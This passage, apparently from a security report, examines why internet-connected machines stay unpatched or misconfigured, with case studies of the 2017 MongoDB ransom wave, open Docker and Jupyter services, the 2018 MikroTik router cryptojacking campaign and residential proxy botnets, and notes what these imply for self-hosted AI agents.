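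The researchers then phoned 482 randomly chosen owners from this list, and 13 gave an interview. Few of the 13 cared much about their site, so the researchers also recruited six people with online shops, who had more to lose. They interviewed eight web developers and one hosting provider as well. With so few participants, the study can show the range of reasons for not updating but not how common each one is.

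The most important reason was how much the owner valued the site. Eight owners said their site didn't matter to them at all. Several ran small businesses that got customers through personal recommendations, and had neglected the website since it was created.

Owners who did value their sites often relied on somebody else to look after them. One shop owner had postponed an update because a friend was rebuilding the server, and was still waiting for the go-ahead when the researchers called. In other cases the owner and the helper each assumed the other was responsible. Some owners couldn't afford professional maintenance. Lack of skill explained only part of the neglect, since the group included a web developer and a man with a doctorate in computer science.

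Eight owners were unaware of any risk from outdated software, and nine thought their site had nothing worth attacking. One developer recalled customers who answered his warnings with "I am just a dog groomer". He pointed out that automated attacks target sites regardless of their content, because the attacker wants to use the server. Three owners knew about the risk and accepted it, but they considered only the danger to themselves and did not mention that an attacker could use the site against other people.

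This helps explain why warnings achieve so little. Hellenthal and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which 17% of notified owners fixed a flaw, compared with 14% of those who received no notice. Most of the fixes would have happened anyway, and the same may be true of the upgrades that followed Nextcloud's warnings.

An abandoned phone usually runs out of power within days, which limits the harm it can do, but an abandoned website can stay online for years. So can an agent on a server if the owner keeps paying the bill.

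### Routers and smart-home devices

The owner of a Nextcloud server can usually install a fix as soon as it comes out. The owner of a router or television has to wait for the manufacturer, as with Boa, so the total delay is the manufacturer's plus the owner's. In the smart-home data, none of the smart devices reported the latest version of cURL or the other three programs. Manufacturers often shipped updates that contained old versions, so even an owner who installed every update immediately could be running outdated software. Prakash and colleagues couldn't tell the two delays apart using network traffic alone. They suggest that owners may also miss update reminders, because many devices can only display them in a phone app that the owner rarely opens.

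Companies never start work on some fixes. Consumer Reports' *More Smart Home Companies Want to Hear from Security Researchers* lists ten companies, including the television maker Vizio, that have neither a dedicated security contact nor a formal policy for receiving reports of flaws.

Other fixes are incomplete. Zorz (2026), in *Patched Zyxel GS1900 switches remained open to in-the-wild exploit (CVE-2026-107441)*, reports that Zyxel network switches with a fix for one flaw were still open to an exploit that attackers had used. Manufacturers can also overlook affected models. Arizona State University's *Researchers race against routers and hackers* describes a study that tested known attacks against 3,569 versions of the software for 566 routers and cameras. The study found 422 previously unidentified combinations of device and attack. The researchers estimated that more than a million devices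 online might be vulnerable even with the manufacturer's latest software. A survival curve that counts every updated device as safe would leave out all of these vulnerable devices.

In October 2026, the security company Bitdefender and the router maker Netgear published a report based on about 10.4 million home routers that they protect. Household devices can stay in use for five to ten years but may get security updates for only two to four, according to *Smart TVs can harbor unpatched security flaws and track what you watch* (Pogorelec, 2026). On those figures, a device spends one to eight years online without support.

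The average home in the report had 24 connected devices, up from 22 a year earlier. Between January and September 2026, the companies logged 1.2 billion observations of a device with a known vulnerability, according to *Angriffsfläche im Smart-Home steigt auf 24 Geräte im Schnitt pro Haushalt* (Ladner, 2026). Televisions accounted for 22.7% of these observations, smart plugs for 22.4% and home storage systems for 22%. Another account gives a total of 6.2 billion, which doesn't fit the shares for each type of device. *IoT : les vulnérabilités persistent sur les équipements connectés* (Le Monde Informatique, 2026) describes smart plugs as cheap devices that people often forget after installing them.

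These shares don't measure how likely a given television is to be hacked. The 270.3 million observations of televisions come to about 26 per household, so the report must have counted the same sets many times. About 90% of the recorded attack events were only scans for open services. Most of the password guessing targeted ordinary computers. Of 466.6 million attempts, 455 million were against Remote Desktop, which people use to control Windows machines from elsewhere. A home computer that runs an agent could be exposed to the same attempts if its owner has opened it to remote access.

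Both companies sell protection for home routers and have an interest in making the problem look serious. Still, according to *Hackers seize on vulnerable IoT devices to spy, pivot and route traffic* (Geller, 2026), the report's main finding is that known vulnerabilities with available patches are by far the biggest risk to connected devices. The end of support therefore explains only part of the exposure, because many devices lack fixes that already exist.

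Attackers can exploit delayed updates without building a botnet. In April 2026, Krebs on Security's *Category Archives* reported that hackers linked to Russian military intelligence had used known flaws in older routers to collect Microsoft Office login tokens from users on more than 18,000 networks. The hackers installed no malware, so a search for infected devices would not have found these routers.

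### What automatic updates change

Most of these owners got stuck at installing the update themselves, a step that automatic updating removes. WordPress installs minor releases automatically unless the owner has turned this off or the site's configuration prevents it. At the time of the scan, Nextcloud's updater only notified the administrator, who then had to start the update. At least six months behind on updates were 24% of WordPress sites, a smaller share than the two-thirds of private servers that were vulnerable.

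That comparison exaggerates the benefit, because Nextcloud counted any server with a known vulnerability, even if the fix had only just been released. The scans were also more than four years apart and covered different kinds of owners. The website study offers some further support, finding that owners installed small patch releases sooner than larger ones and that the speed varied with the type of software. Demir and colleagues assume that automatic updates in products such as WordPress and Shopware explain much of the variation, but they didn't test this.

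Earlier research that Prakash and colleagues review also suggests that silent updates, which install without asking the user, work best. The fall in Mirai infections after Deutsche Telekom patched its customers' routers supports this, since the customers had to do little. These findings make a good case for automatic updates, although none of these studies compared similar machines with and without them.

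Installing updates quickly has also become more important, but few owners check for them every few hours. Nextcloud warned in its account of the scan that patching even hours after a flaw becomes public might be too late. Ladner quotes a Bitdefender executive who says criminals now use AI to attack newly discovered flaws in hours instead of days.

Even so, automatic updates had failed to reach nearly a quarter of the WordPress sites. All but one of the sites covered in the interviews could have moved to a newer release within the same branch, which should have caused little disruption. Some owners had deliberately avoided updates. Eleven of the 19 worried that an update would break something, especially the plugins that add features to a site. "Never touch a running system," said the owner of a car-accessories shop, who had decided to build a new website rather than risk updating the old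 one.

The fear has some basis. Before version 12, a Nextcloud security update could disable the apps users had added. Demir and colleagues found that about 3% of the version changes on websites were downgrades, and owners may have made some of these to undo an update that caused trouble. But most of the WordPress owners had never had a serious problem with an update. An automatic updater also installs whatever its publisher sends, which is dangerous if the publisher turns hostile.

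Refusing updates can be reasonable for an individual owner, because an update that breaks an online shop loses the owner sales the same day, while much of the harm from a hijacked server falls on strangers. Turning updates on by default works partly because it protects owners who never think about them. OpenClaw's updater is off by default, so an agent stays on its old version if its owner never thinks about updates.

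## The 2017 MongoDB ransom wave: servers left open by their settings

In January 2017 attackers erased about 30,000 databases that ran on MongoDB, a program that websites and companies use to store records. The owners had put the databases on the internet with settings that let anyone read, change or delete the contents without a password, so the attackers could erase them without exploiting a flaw in any program. Installing updates promptly would not necessarily have helped, because an update normally keeps the owner's settings.

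### How the wave unfolded

The attack took little more than a search engine and a short script. KrebsOnSecurity (2017) gives the steps as described by Niall Merrigan, an IT consultant who helped victims. The attacker searched Shodan for open MongoDB servers, connected without logging in, listed the databases and deleted them, sometimes after downloading a copy. The attacker then left a new database with a name such as "readme" or "readplease", containing contact details and a demand for bitcoin.

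In *Instances of new and destructive ransomware grow rapidly*, the pseudonymous blogger Dissent (2017) dates the first group, Harak1r1, to around 21 December 2016. Within days of the first press coverage, a second group was leaving almost identical ransom notes with its own bitcoin address. By 5 January, a third group had 221 victims.

Merrigan and Victor Gevers, the researcher who discovered the extortion, kept a public document listing victims and demands. The first four counts below come from SiliconANGLE's *27,000 MongoDB database installations hijacked, held for ransom* (2017), which dates the start of the attacks to New Year's Day. The last count comes from *Need help because your MongoDB installation was hit by ransomware* (2017).

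| January 2017 | Databases hijacked | Doubling time since previous count |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | |
| 3 | 2,000 | 14 hours |
| 6 | 10,500 | 30 hours |
| 9 | 27,000 | 53 hours |
| 12 | more than 32,000 | about 12 days |

The count grew like that of a worm infection, although the erased databases did not spread the attack, as cameras infected with Mirai did by searching for further victims. It probably rose because new groups joined in, and slowed because the attackers were running out of untouched servers.

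The groups then began replacing each other's ransom notes. Merrigan could repeat a Shodan search after a few minutes and find new notes at the same addresses. Victims could not tell which group had their data, if any did, and hardly anyone who paid got files back. Merrigan advised victims not to pay, or at least to ask first for one or two of the deleted files as proof.

*Hands Off my Database* (Iffländer, Dmitrienko and colleagues, 2019) concluded that such attackers kept no copy of the data. The paper traced 160 payments to the MongoDB attackers' known addresses, worth 26.35 bitcoin, or very roughly $25,000 at early 2017 prices. That is about one payment for every 200 erased databases. In a survey of 123 victims cited in the paper, 8% had paid, but people who answer such a survey probably cared more than most victims about their data. Only 11% of respondents had a recent backup.

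The attacks continued despite the poor returns. Later in 2017 a single group hit 22,000 servers and demanded 0.15 bitcoin, then about $650, from each victim, according to Trend Micro's *Hacking Groups Attack More than 20 Thousand MongoDB Databases*. *Measuring and Clustering Network Attackers using Medium-Interaction Honeypots* (2022) reproduces a later ransom note that attackers left on a decoy server. They posed as a Swedish security researcher who had rescued the stolen files and wanted 0.1 bitcoin to return them.

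### Why so many databases were open

By default, older database programs such as MySQL and PostgreSQL accepted connections only from the same machine and required some form of login, as Shodan's *It's the Data, Stupid!* explained in 2015. Early versions of MongoDB accepted connections from any address and required no password. Rapid7's *The Ransomware Chronicles* (2017) attributes such defaults to a wish to make experimenting easy. They do little harm on a laptop behind a home router, but on a rented server with a public address they let anyone on the internet into the database.

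A user named Roman Shtylman reported the problem to MongoDB in February 2012. The developers added a safer settings file to the project's code in September 2013, but Shodan found that a maintenance release from April 2015 still lacked it. According to MongoDB's *3.6 compatibility*, the official packages for the main Linux families accepted only local connections from version 2.6 onwards, while other downloads stayed open until version 3.6. The company announced the 3.6 change in May 2017, four months after the ransom wave and more than five years after Shtylman's report.

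Cloud hosting prolonged the problem. Most of the open databases that Shodan found in 2015 were hosted by companies such as DigitalOcean and Amazon. Hosting companies offer images, which are ready-made copies of a system with the software already installed. Shodan suspected that these images were not updated often, so customers were installing old and insecure versions. In January 2017 Rapid7 found that several companies published instructions for securing MongoDB, while others had dead links or no instructions at all. Most offered no image that was secure from the start. A reader of KrebsOnSecurity commented that attackers had just hit a test server set up from one such image with its default settings.

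Other people's instructions can also undo a safe default. Since the change, MongoDB has displayed a startup warning that remote machines can't connect, with instructions for fixing this. MongoDB's *Bind to localhost by default* (2017) describes a single option that opens the server to every address again. *No Keys to the Kingdom Required* (Karl, Musch and colleagues, 2022) reports a clearer case in Jupyter Notebook, a program for writing and running code in a web browser. Jupyter Notebook began to require a password in December 2016, and many users complained that they were locked out. The accepted answer on a popular programming forum, on a page with more than 80,000 views, calls removing the password "very unsafe" but explains how to do it.

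### What the safer default achieved

The number of open MongoDB databases has fallen considerably. Shodan counted nearly 30,000 in 2015, and a scan by three students at Saarland University found nearly 40,000, according to SecurityWeek. A later scan by RedHunt Labs found 21,387 (*Thousands of Unauthenticated Databases Exposed on the Internet*). In January 2026, the security company Flare found 3,100 among the more than 200,000 MongoDB servers it could detect online.

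These scans used different methods, so the size of the fall is uncertain. The new default is a likely cause, but hosting companies may also have improved their images, and some owners presumably learned from losing their data. MongoDB's change also left the password optional. Carminati, Polino and Zanero (2020), in *NoSQL Breakdown*, examined several newer database programs whose default settings still allowed access without a login. They scanned 67.7 million addresses at cloud companies between October 2019 and March 2020 and found 12,276 misconfigured databases, about one for every 5,500 addresses. Strangers could alter the data behind 742 websites, which could let an attacker tamper with the sites themselves.

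For databases that remain open, the risk of ransom has hardly changed. At the end of January 2017, attackers were holding to ransom half of the roughly 56,000 MongoDB servers in Rapid7's scan. Nine years later, SecurityWeek reported that 1,416 of the 3,100 open databases Flare found, or 45.6%, had a ransom note in place of their contents. The title of Morag (2026), *MongoDB Ransom Isn't Back*, implies that the attacks never stopped.

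### Elasticsearch, Redis and Meow

In mid-January 2017 the extortion spread to Elasticsearch, a program for searching large collections of data. Merrigan first counted just over 600 affected installations out of roughly 35,000 that were reachable, according to Infosec Institute. By the end of the month Rapid7 found that attackers held more than 10,000 of about 18,000 servers, or 58%. Elastic, the company behind the program, stressed in *Protecting Against Attacks that Hold Your Data for Ransom* that the attackers had used neither malware nor a flaw in the product, and that proper configuration would easily have prevented the loss. This was true, but it left prevention entirely to owners, many of whom had never changed a setting.

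Publicity makes owners act, though not for long. In *A One-Year Perspective on Exposed In-memory Key-Value Stores*, Fiebig and Feldmann tracked the daily number of open servers running Redis, a program that keeps data in memory so websites can fetch it quickly. The number grew by about 62 a day from February to early November 2015. In late October, Redis's lead developer published a way to take over the whole machine through an open Redis server. The attacker stores their own login key in the database, then makes Redis save the database as the file that lists the keys allowed to log in to the machine.

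Little happened until programming news sites covered the story on 12 November. Over the next month the number of open servers fell by more than two-thirds. In January the number started to rise again, by about 109 a day, nearly twice the earlier rate. Fiebig and Feldmann conclude that administrators stay alert to a severe problem for about a month. The number of open servers running memcached, a similar program that this attack did not affect, rose throughout to almost 200,000.

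In July 2020, an automated script began overwriting the contents of open Elasticsearch and MongoDB databases with random characters and the word "meow". It wiped several thousand within days. The attacker didn't ask for money or leave an explanation. The Meow attacks show that open databases are in danger even when ransoms aren't profitable, because deleting the data takes an attacker almost no effort.

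### Services that give control of the machine

An attacker can use an open Docker or Kubernetes service to gain a machine for attacking others, which erasing a database doesn't provide. Docker runs programs in containers, which keep each program separate from the rest of the system, and Kubernetes manages containers across many machines. Both accept commands over a network. Anyone who can send those commands without logging in can start any program and, with Docker, give it access to the host's disk. As with MongoDB, updates don't help, because the attacker is using a normal feature.

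Karl and colleagues investigated 25 popular programs with this kind of administrative access, including website software and notebooks such as Jupyter. Eighteen could be open to strangers, nine of them by default. On 3 June 2021 the researchers scanned almost the entire public internet in 22 hours and found 4,221 open hosts. They also set up a decoy for each of the 18 programs and watched the decoys for four weeks. The table gives results for six of the programs.

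| Program | Hosts found | Open without a login | First attack on the decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hadoop (data processing) | 923 | 556 (60%) | 48 minutes |
| Docker | 893 | 657 (74%) | 6.7 hours |
| Jupyter Notebook | 9,549 | 313 (3.3%) | 2 days |
| Jenkins (software builds) | 2,440 | 80 (3.3%) | 7 days |
| Nomad (cluster management) | 1,231 | 729 (59%) | none |
| Kubernetes | 706,235 | 495 (0.1%) | none |

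Default settings explain much of the difference in the third column. Hadoop, Docker and Nomad were open by default, while Kubernetes was not. But Kubernetes was so common on the internet that, even with only 0.1% of its hosts open, it had almost as many open hosts as Docker.

The waiting times are less reliable because each comes from a single decoy. Attackers broke into the WordPress decoy in less than three hours, for example, then left it alone for more than a week. The average time between repeated attacks is a better measure, and it was about 20 minutes for the Hadoop decoy and five hours for the Docker decoy. Attackers hit only seven of the 18 programs, and five attackers were responsible for about two-thirds of the 2,195 attacks. Nomad was as widely open as Hadoop, yet nobody attacked it, so exposure alone doesn't determine which machines attackers take. They also need to have added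 the program to their scripts. Most of the break-ins the researchers examined led to cryptojacking.

Owners were much slower than the fastest attackers. The researchers checked the 4,221 open hosts every three hours, and more than half were still open after four weeks. About 43% had disappeared, because somebody had switched them off or a firewall now blocked access. Only 139 hosts, or 3.2%, were still online with the problem fixed. That figure may be too high, because an attacker who completes a half-finished WordPress installation also closes it to everyone else.

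Companies that paid for security checks could still be unaware of openings in their servers. Karl and colleagues ran two leading commercial scanners against their decoys. One detected five of the 18 openings, and the other detected three. One of the scans took so long that attackers broke into several decoys before it finished.

A safer default also takes years to reach existing machines. More than four years after Jupyter Notebook began to require a password, very old versions made up less than 5% of the installations but 80% of the open ones.

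### MongoDB flaws in 2025 and 2026

A password protects a database from ransom scripts, but not from a flaw that attackers can use before logging in. MongoDB disclosed such a flaw, soon nicknamed MongoBleed, on 19 December 2025. It was in the code that unpacks compressed messages, and this compression is on by default, according to Censys' *December 27 Advisory* (2025). An attacker could send a malformed message and get back fragments of the server's memory, which might contain passwords or API keys.

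Working attack code was public by 26 December. Three days later the Shadowserver Foundation, which scans the internet for insecure machines, found 78,725 reachable MongoDB servers and flagged 74,854 of them (95%) as possibly unpatched (CyberInsider, *Over 87000 MongoDB instances remain exposed to MongoBleed attacks*, 2025). Censys counted about 87,000 potentially vulnerable servers, and Unit 42, a security company's research group, counted about 146,000.

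At most about 5% of the servers in Shadowserver's scan therefore had the fix after ten days, close to the share of Nextcloud owners who upgraded within ten days of a warning. The timing was unusually bad because many security teams were on holiday. Shadowserver identified vulnerable servers by version number, so its count may include some whose owners had protected them by turning compression off.

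Nobody knows how many servers lost data. Several security companies reported attacks, but a researcher at the security company Wiz says in CyberScoop's *MongoBleed defect swirls, stamping out hope of year-end respite* (2025) that the flaw leaves no malware on the disk and no lasting trace that anyone read the memory. Another expert quoted there doubted that extracting anything useful was as easy as people assumed. This uncertainty creates extra work for owners. Rapid7's *MongoBleed CVE-2025-14847* advises them to replace every password and key that might have leaked as well as install the fix, and warns that unsupported versions will not get one.

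In November 2026 MongoDB disclosed a potentially worse flaw. Under certain conditions an attacker could run programs on the server without logging in, according to Security NEXT's *「MongoDB Server」にRCE脆弱性* (2026). The company released fixes for seven branches of the software and knew of no attacks at the time. CERT-FR's *Multiples vulnérabilités dans MongoDB Core Server* (2026), a French government notice, lists at least 14 MongoDB security bulletins from the same day. Even if the owner never installs these fixes, attackers on the internet cannot reach a server that accepts only local connections, which has been the default since version 3.6.

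## MikroTik routers in 2018: mining on machines whose owners did not notice

Unlike a ransom attack, which the victim has to know about, cryptojacking works best when nobody notices it. In the summer of 2018, several groups of attackers began taking over routers made by MikroTik, a Latvian company, and used hundreds of thousands of them to mine the cryptocurrency Monero.

### How the routers inserted mining code

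MikroTik sells to households and internet providers, and its whole range runs the same operating system, RouterOS. The flaw was in the service behind WinBox, a program for changing a router's settings from another computer. An attacker could send a crafted request, get back the file of usernames and passwords, and log in as the administrator.

According to MikroTik (2018), the company fixed the flaw within a day of its discovery in April 2018, and routers with the default firewall switched on were never vulnerable. MikroTik's *Winbox vulnerability* told owners that the upgrade was free and took two clicks. Even so, Tenable's *MikroTik RouterOS Vulnerabilities* estimated in October that nearly 70% of the routers it could identify still lacked the fix. If the unpatched share fell at a constant percentage rate, it would halve about every eleven months.

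The first mining infections appeared in July, almost three months after the fix. The attacker set the router's firewall to send all unencrypted web requests to a proxy on the router. The proxy returned a page that contained a mining script and showed the requested website in a frame filling the window. The browser mined Monero for as long as the page stayed open, even when the person followed links inside the frame.

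The mining ran on the computers and phones connected through the router, not on the router itself. Those devices might belong to one household or to hundreds of an internet provider's customers.

### How many routers, and for how long

Bijmans, Booij and Doerr published the main study of the campaign in 2019, and Bijmans (2025) reprints it in *Measuring Cybercrime*. Twice a week from July 2018 to April 2019, they searched Censys's scans for MikroTik proxy pages that contained mining code. They could do this only because the attackers had needlessly left those pages visible to the whole internet. The data would not include routers hijacked by a more careful attacker.

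Each page also contained a site key, which identifies the account the mining service pays, so the researchers could see which account each router mined for. They used Shodan's records to check when each router had first appeared in a public list, and a network telescope of about 130,000 unused addresses to observe attackers scanning for victims. They estimated traffic and earnings from a sample of connection records supplied by a large network operator.

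Bijmans and colleagues found mining code on MikroTik routers at 1,452,550 IP addresses, with a peak of 460,618 at one time on 19 December 2018. They equate the total with about 70% of all MikroTik routers in use, but a router whose address changed would be counted more than once, so the peak is a safer guide to the size of the campaign.

Half of the infections disappeared within 18 days, and 30% lasted more than 50 days. These figures are also based on addresses, so some infections probably continued under a new address. The attackers kept adding routers to replace those they lost, so many of the groups of infected routers stayed fairly steady in size.

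Rival attackers made some of the replacements. Attackers usually left the flaw open, so anyone else could log in and substitute their own site key. During the study, 55% of the routers had more than one key, and 15% had five or more. Some routers kept contacting the previous attacker's server for commands after a new attacker had taken over.

However, the 55% is an upper limit on the share of routers that changed hands, because not every change of key was a theft. Of the 140 keys the study found, 40 appeared in four blocks of ten with the same settings and similar histories, and Bijmans attributes all 40 to one attacker. Spreading the routers over several accounts meant that a mining service could not stop all the attacker's income by blocking one account.

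### What one router earned

The researchers estimated each account's income by multiplying the number of web connections through its routers, the average length of a visit, the mining speed of a typical browser, and the price of Monero. They assumed visits of 293 seconds and a speed of 25 hashes (attempts at the mining puzzle) per second. The ten highest-earning accounts together earned an estimated $1.27 million a month. An earlier study using a similar method estimated $41,000 a month for the ten most successful operators who put miners on websites.

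To make the two studies comparable, the researchers used the earlier study's price of $253 per Monero. At the average price during the router campaign, about $92, the total would be roughly $460,000. Even that may be too high, because the formula counts every connection as a separate visit, although a browser can open several for one page, and doesn't subtract the mining service's fee. Coinhive, the most widely used service at first, charged 30%.

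Dividing an account's monthly income by its number of routers gives the earnings per device. The account whose key begins with hsFAjj had 167,182 routers at its peak and an estimated income of $70,551 a month:

$70,551 / (167,182 × 30 days) ≈ $0.014 per router per day

At the actual price of Monero, that is half a cent. The table repeats the calculation for three other accounts. It divides by the peak number of routers, so it somewhat understates what each router earned on an average day.

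| Account | Routers at peak | Estimated monthly income | Per router per day | At the actual Monero price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hsFAjj | 167,182 | $70,551 | 1.4 cents | 0.5 cents |
| 4983e3 | 64,539 | $139,558 | 7 cents | 2.6 cents |
| 48zUYB | 26,122 | $222,136 | 28 cents | 10 cents |
| 6a9929 | 13,815 | $194,590 | 47 cents | 17 cents |

The hsFAjj attacker was among the first to use the method and ran the most elaborate infrastructure, but the 6a9929 attacker, who took almost all their routers from public lists, earned over 30 times as much per router. Earnings depended more on how many people used each router than on how many routers an attacker controlled. Six of the ten highest-earning routers were in Iraq, where MikroTik equipment was much less common than in Brazil or Indonesia. These busy routers tended to keep the same few keys. Attackers did not compete harder for them, perhaps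 because most rivals were looking elsewhere.

### Why miners look for neglected machines

Half a cent a day from mining would not justify buying a router or paying for the electricity used by the computers behind it. An attacker pays for neither and can use a script to find the router and log in at almost no cost.

The income from each router is its daily earnings multiplied by the number of days before somebody removes the script. Over the median 18 days, at the actual price of Monero, an hsFAjj router brought in about 9 cents and a 6a9929 router about $3. For comparison, the traced MongoDB ransoms of January 2017 come to roughly 80 cents per erased database. LevelBlue's *Mass MikroTik Router Infection*, by a researcher who investigated the campaign as it began, says in general terms that one ransom payment is worth more than a day's mining, but that fewer victims were paying and a hidden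 miner can run for a long time.

A miner therefore gains more from a machine that nobody inspects than from a fast one whose owner soon cleans it. This helps explain why miners use servers with open administrative services such as Docker.

Small margins also make mining sensitive to prices. Monero lost 60% of its value between early November and early December 2018, and from December most of the attackers no longer replaced the routers they lost. Other uses of a hijacked router don't depend on the price of a currency. *Characterising attacks targeting low-cost routers*, a 2020 study of MikroTik devices, found more than 3,000 tunnels that attackers had set up for eavesdropping.

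### What an owner could have noticed

The most direct symptom was a slow computer. Mining can slow a computer badly, but so can an old browser or a poor connection, and the people affected often had no control over the router. LevelBlue describes a Reddit user in Brazil who found mining code in every page they visited. Changing the network settings and then removing their own router did not help, because the infected router apparently belonged to their internet provider.

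Another clue was that the browser's address bar showed the router's address instead of the website's. But the page's title showed the address the person had typed, and recent browsers gave no security warning in the researchers' tests. One attacker soon made the script harder to spot by restricting it to error pages. Trend Micro's *Over 200,000 MikroTik Routers Compromised in Cryptojacking Campaign* says the attacker did this after internet providers and security researchers had noticed the slowness and extra traffic.

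An electricity bill is a much weaker sign of mining. If mining adds 30 watts to a computer's consumption for four hours a day, it uses 3.6 kilowatt-hours a month, which costs about 70 cents at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. Few people would notice this on a household bill, and an internet provider that owned the infected router wouldn't receive that bill.

A cloud bill can be a clearer sign of mining, but only if the hosting company charges by use. Mining on a server rented for a fixed $5 a month doesn't change the bill. An attacker who can start more machines on the owner's account may raise the bill enough that the owner investigates.

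Mining leads to fewer outside complaints than spam or DDoS attacks, which have victims elsewhere who may contact the provider. The MikroTik campaign did reach some outsiders, because a website behind an infected router could pass the mining script to its visitors, as a Brazilian hospital's website did. Those visitors would have had to work out where the script came from before they could complain to the right people.

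### Who did notice

Outsiders discovered the campaign by looking at many networks at once. According to LevelBlue, a researcher saw a surge of Coinhive scripts in Brazil on 31 July 2018 and used Shodan to find more than 70,000 affected MikroTik devices. *ICLab* (2019) reports that a project measuring internet censorship had recorded the script by 21 July, ten days before the earliest public report it identifies, but nobody was analysing the project's records continuously.

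There is less evidence about the owners. In October 2018, ZDNet's *A mysterious grey-hat is patching people's outdated MikroTik routers* reported that a man calling himself Alexey claimed to have broken into more than 100,000 unpatched routers to block access from outside. He left an explanation and a contact address in the comments of each router's firewall settings. About 50 owners, or one in 2,000, contacted him, and most of them were outraged. These are his own figures, and other owners may have read the explanation without replying. But owners had to open the firewall settings to see it, so the low response is consistent with few of them ever doing so.

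Website owners also seem not to have noticed mining scripts on their sites. When Coinhive announced in February 2019 that it was closing, few sites that carried its script switched to another mining service. Bijmans takes this as a sign that many of the owners had not installed the script themselves. An owner mining on purpose would have had a reason to replace it.

Individual owners don't seem to have ended most of the router infections either. On 26 January 2019, the mining scripts disappeared from about 87% of the infected routers, across every country and network. The researchers found no coordinated clean-up to explain this, and Censys had not changed its scanning. The cause remains unknown, but hundreds of thousands of owners are unlikely to have acted independently at the same time.

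In June 2019, INTERPOL, the international police organization, counted more than 20,000 hacked routers in Southeast Asia, 18% of the world total. Over the next five months, police and national security teams in ten countries located the routers, patched them and contacted the victims, who learned of the infection that way. Infections fell by 78%. INTERPOL gives no figure for regions without such an operation, so some of the decline might have happened anyway.

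MikroTik now tries to reach owners itself. In September 2026 attackers began exploiting two new flaws that gave them full control of routers that accepted remote SSH logins from the internet. More than 120,000 devices were exposed in this way, according to *MikroTik patches flaws currently being exploited to take over routers* (Constantin, 2026). CERT Polska's *MikroTrick* (2026) reports that the company released fixes on 3 September, but successful attacks had begun by 2 September at the latest.

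For the first time, MikroTik sent a notification to the phones of people who had installed its app. The new versions of RouterOS also check for known traces of a break-in each time the router starts, disable the suspicious settings they recognize, and set a warning marker, "Flagged". CERT Polska's *Critical vulnerabilities in MikroTik RouterOS are being actively exploited. Immediate update recommended* (2026) cautions that a router without the marker may still have been hacked. The check comes with the update, so an owner who never updates doesn't get it, and one who never opens the settings or logs may not see the result.

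### The same signals on an agent's host

The owner of a personal agent would be unlikely to notice a miner that used only spare capacity on a fixed-price server. The agent would keep answering messages, the hosting bill would stay the same, and nobody else would have reason to complain. Talking to the agent every day wouldn't necessarily help, because a miner can run beside it without affecting what it writes.

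Misuse is easier to discover when it harms the owner. The owner may hear from contacts about strange emails, find that needed files have been deleted, or be billed for inference run with a stolen API key. The MikroTik campaign is a precedent only for attackers who take too little from each owner to produce such signs.

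## Kimwolf and IPIDEA: home connections rented out with half-consent

Mining Monero on hijacked routers became less attractive when its price fell. Renting out home internet connections has proved a steadier way to earn money from devices that nobody watches, and it doesn't always require hacking them. Many owners agreed to something, such as a free app's terms, without realizing that strangers' traffic would pass through their home. In late 2025 the operators of a botnet called Kimwolf used this market to infect about two million devices.

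### What a residential proxy sells

Websites can see the internet address each request comes from, and many block or double-check requests from data centers. Residential proxy services sell the use of household addresses, which attract less suspicion. *Your IP, Their Traffic* (Corrons and Rubín, 2026) reports that businesses buy this access to monitor prices, check that their advertisements appear, and collect web pages, including for AI training. Customers of Bright Data, one of the largest providers, include McDonald's and Deloitte.

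Criminals and spies use the same services. In one week of January 2026, Google saw more than 550 of the threat groups it tracks using IP addresses from IPIDEA (Help Net Security's *Google disrupts proxy network used by 550+ threat groups*). IPIDEA, a China-based company, ran the largest network at the time. The network operator Lumen found the working files of a fraudster in Vietnam who held more than 2,000 stolen card records. The fraudster's scripts selected home IP addresses in particular US states, so a purchase with a Texan's card could appear to come from Texas.

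Large services sell traffic by the gigabyte, with discounts for volume. Smaller ones often sell a specific address, which is worth more in some cities. The people who supply the devices earn very little from each. GreedyRat, a botnet of TV boxes, may bring in about $70,000 a month, and one of its accounts alone had more than 450,000 active devices, according to ThreatRoundup's *GreedyRat Turns Cheap Android TV Boxes Into a Bandwidth Black Market* (2026). That works out to at most about half a cent per device per day, roughly what the largest MikroTik mining account earned from each router. GreedyRat's operators install six to eight bandwidth-selling programs on every box, so several services can sell the same connection at once.

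### How much the owners knew

The best-informed owners are those who install an app that pays them for unused bandwidth, but even they often don't understand what they have agreed to. In a US survey by Corrons and Rubín, 17.2% of respondents said they used such an app, but only 8.8% could correctly identify how residential proxies work. Even if all of that 8.8% were users, about half of the users did not understand what they had joined. After an explanation, 76.5% of respondents said they would be concerned about strangers' traffic on their home connection.

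The 17.2% comes from a survey by Gen, which sells security software, and may be too high. Gen detected proxy software on only about 56,000 of the US Windows computers it protects, though that count leaves out phones and televisions. Some respondents may also have confused these apps with other reward apps.

The person who accepts the payment also can't consent for everyone affected. Internet providers often forbid customers from reselling their connection, and a phone with a proxy app adds the Wi-Fi of any café it joins to the proxy network.

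Owners know less when the proxy is part of another app. For example, developers can earn money by adding a proxy company's code to a free game. With Bright Data's component, users are at least asked to choose between seeing ads, paying, and sharing idle bandwidth, according to CrowdSec's *Inside a Residential Proxy Botnet* (2026). Other apps hide the proxy component entirely, as Google (2026) warned when it acted against NetNut, another large proxy service.

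In June 2026 the tracking company Spur found these components in 42% of the apps available for LG's smart TVs and in more than a quarter of those for Samsung's, Krebs on Security (2026) reported. The percentages don't measure how many of these apps asked permission or how many people had installed them. LG announced in July that it would suspend such apps, and Samsung has since banned them.

Buyers of unofficial TV boxes usually understand the benefit much better than what they give up for it. The Superbox, sold by retailers such as Walmart for about $400, was advertised as giving access to more than 2,200 pay-per-view and streaming services without a subscription. To use it, the owner had to install software that relayed other people's traffic, according to Krebs on Security's *Is Your Android TV Streaming Box Part of a Botnet?* (2025). A buyer might well suspect that free Netflix is against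 the rules, but wouldn't guess that their home connection was also being rented out.

Some owners never get to choose whether their connection is rented out. In early November 2026, Google announced that it and its partners had dismantled XCPE, a botnet of more than 1.3 million TV boxes. Google concluded that the manufacturer, Videostrong, had installed the malware itself and sold access to criminals (Krebs on Security's *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (2026)). *Preloaded backdoors and residential proxies on home Android TV boxes* (2026) reports that some of the affected models had official Android certification, so careful shopping would not always have helped. Prompt updating would not have protected every owner of a GreedyRat box either, because at least one manufacturer's own update delivered the malware.

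### How Kimwolf got behind the router

A home router normally blocks connections from outside unless a device in the home has requested them. This alone protects many badly secured devices from a scanner like Mirai's. Kimwolf's operators found a way to reach such devices from inside the home network.

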